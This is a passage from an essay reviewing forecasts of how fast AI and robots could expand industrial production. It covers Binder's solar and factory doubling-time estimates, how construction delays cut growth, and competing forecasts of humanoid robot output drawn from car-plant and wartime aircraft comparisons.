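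His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If the task were electrical work, most people would need years of training first. Twentyfold growth is also only a little more than four doublings. Trammell and Korinek, also economists, conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automation will be complete.

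Fast growth would not require every firm to cooperate. An AI company that wanted to expand chip production would need ASML's lithography machines, and ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait to deal with a competitor. The AI company could try to buy ASML, hire its staff or order directly from its suppliers, but replacing a firm with that much specialised knowledge would probably take many months, even for a very capable AI. ASML would presumably sell to somebody, so a refusal would hurt a single company trying to outgrow everyone else much more than it would hurt the world economy.

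### Faster methods and solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder's later essays allow production methods to change. In the third, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only for human workers, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revives older methods that needed more labour but less equipment. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five, because it needs less machinery per ton of steel. Together these changes give estimated doubling times of four to eight months. These estimates are less certain than the annual figure, partly because Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far engineers could cut down each type of equipment and had no measurements to check its answers against.

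Delays cost more as growth speeds up. If all new capital takes a fixed time to come into use, then

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

because the plants that open today come from what a smaller economy could afford when builders started them. The table compares an economy that would double in 10.5 months without delays with one whose capital is ten times as productive.

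| Delay | Ordinary capital doubles in | Tenfold better capital doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

If new capital takes two years to build, making capital ten times as productive makes growth less than three times as fast. Build time therefore matters most to the forecasts that industry could double in weeks.

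The fourth essay in *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes such a forecast for solar power. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy needed to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a system to last one year, with panels made of thin plastic film and perovskite, a light-absorbing material. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would produce the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and the time to build them, the system would double in 16 days. Slow transport could stretch this to about a month.

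The estimate assumes abundant robot labour and perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes at scale. It also assumes that robots build most plants in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in up to five. The closest precedent is the Leishenshan hospital in Wuhan, which partly opened after about two weeks, but its builders assembled rooms that factories could already make. If the plants took ten months, like Tesla's in Shanghai, the average wait would be about five months. By the formula above, a system that doubled in 13 days without delays would then double in about nine weeks. This is somewhat pessimistic because the delay would affect only the factories, not the panels.

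Solar power could in principle grow much faster than it does now, but this does not show that a whole economy could grow as fast. Binder himself warns that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and may slow growth. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the panels need, would also run out after the world's present power use had doubled two or three times. Other designs might avoid caesium, and seawater contains more iodine.

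### A billion robots from car factories

Other forecasters start with the robots. Todd estimates how many could be built by comparing their weight with that of cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car plants were half as efficient at making robots, they could produce about 840 million a year. Todd thinks production could reach a billion within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history.

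In a reply to Todd, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, recalled that American wartime production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that human managers with wartime urgency could increase robot output about tenfold a year. Aircraft output as a whole grew more slowly than that, rising about 13-fold by weight from 1940 to 1942, or 3.6-fold a year. Only small categories came close to growing tenfold in a year, such as heavy bombers, whose output grew eightfold in 1942.

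Humanoid production would take just under five years to grow from 16,000 in 2025 to a billion a year if it grew tenfold annually, and almost nine years if it grew 3.6-fold, a rate aircraft makers could not sustain.

Weight is also a poor guide to how many humanoid robots a car factory could make, because each needs 20 to 40 precision reducers for its joints. Making Todd's 840 million robots a year would take about 1,700 times the present supply of the scarcest types of reducer. Denain and Rivière think this supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily in them.

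Denain and Rivière estimate what would happen if such a surge came at the end of 2027 and people still ran the factories. Building plants would take much of the first year. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and some 40,000 construction workers, a small workforce by wartime standards. The estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, which could speed this up.

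Lee is more sceptical than Todd. In his discussion with Cotra, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. He appears to mean total robots, not yearly output, which puts his forecast even further behind Todd's. His forecast is close to what the wartime growth rates suggest for human managers. If Todd is right that superintelligence could work two to ten times faster, the nine years would shrink to between one and four and a half, but only if toolmakers and reducer factories expanded at the same pace.
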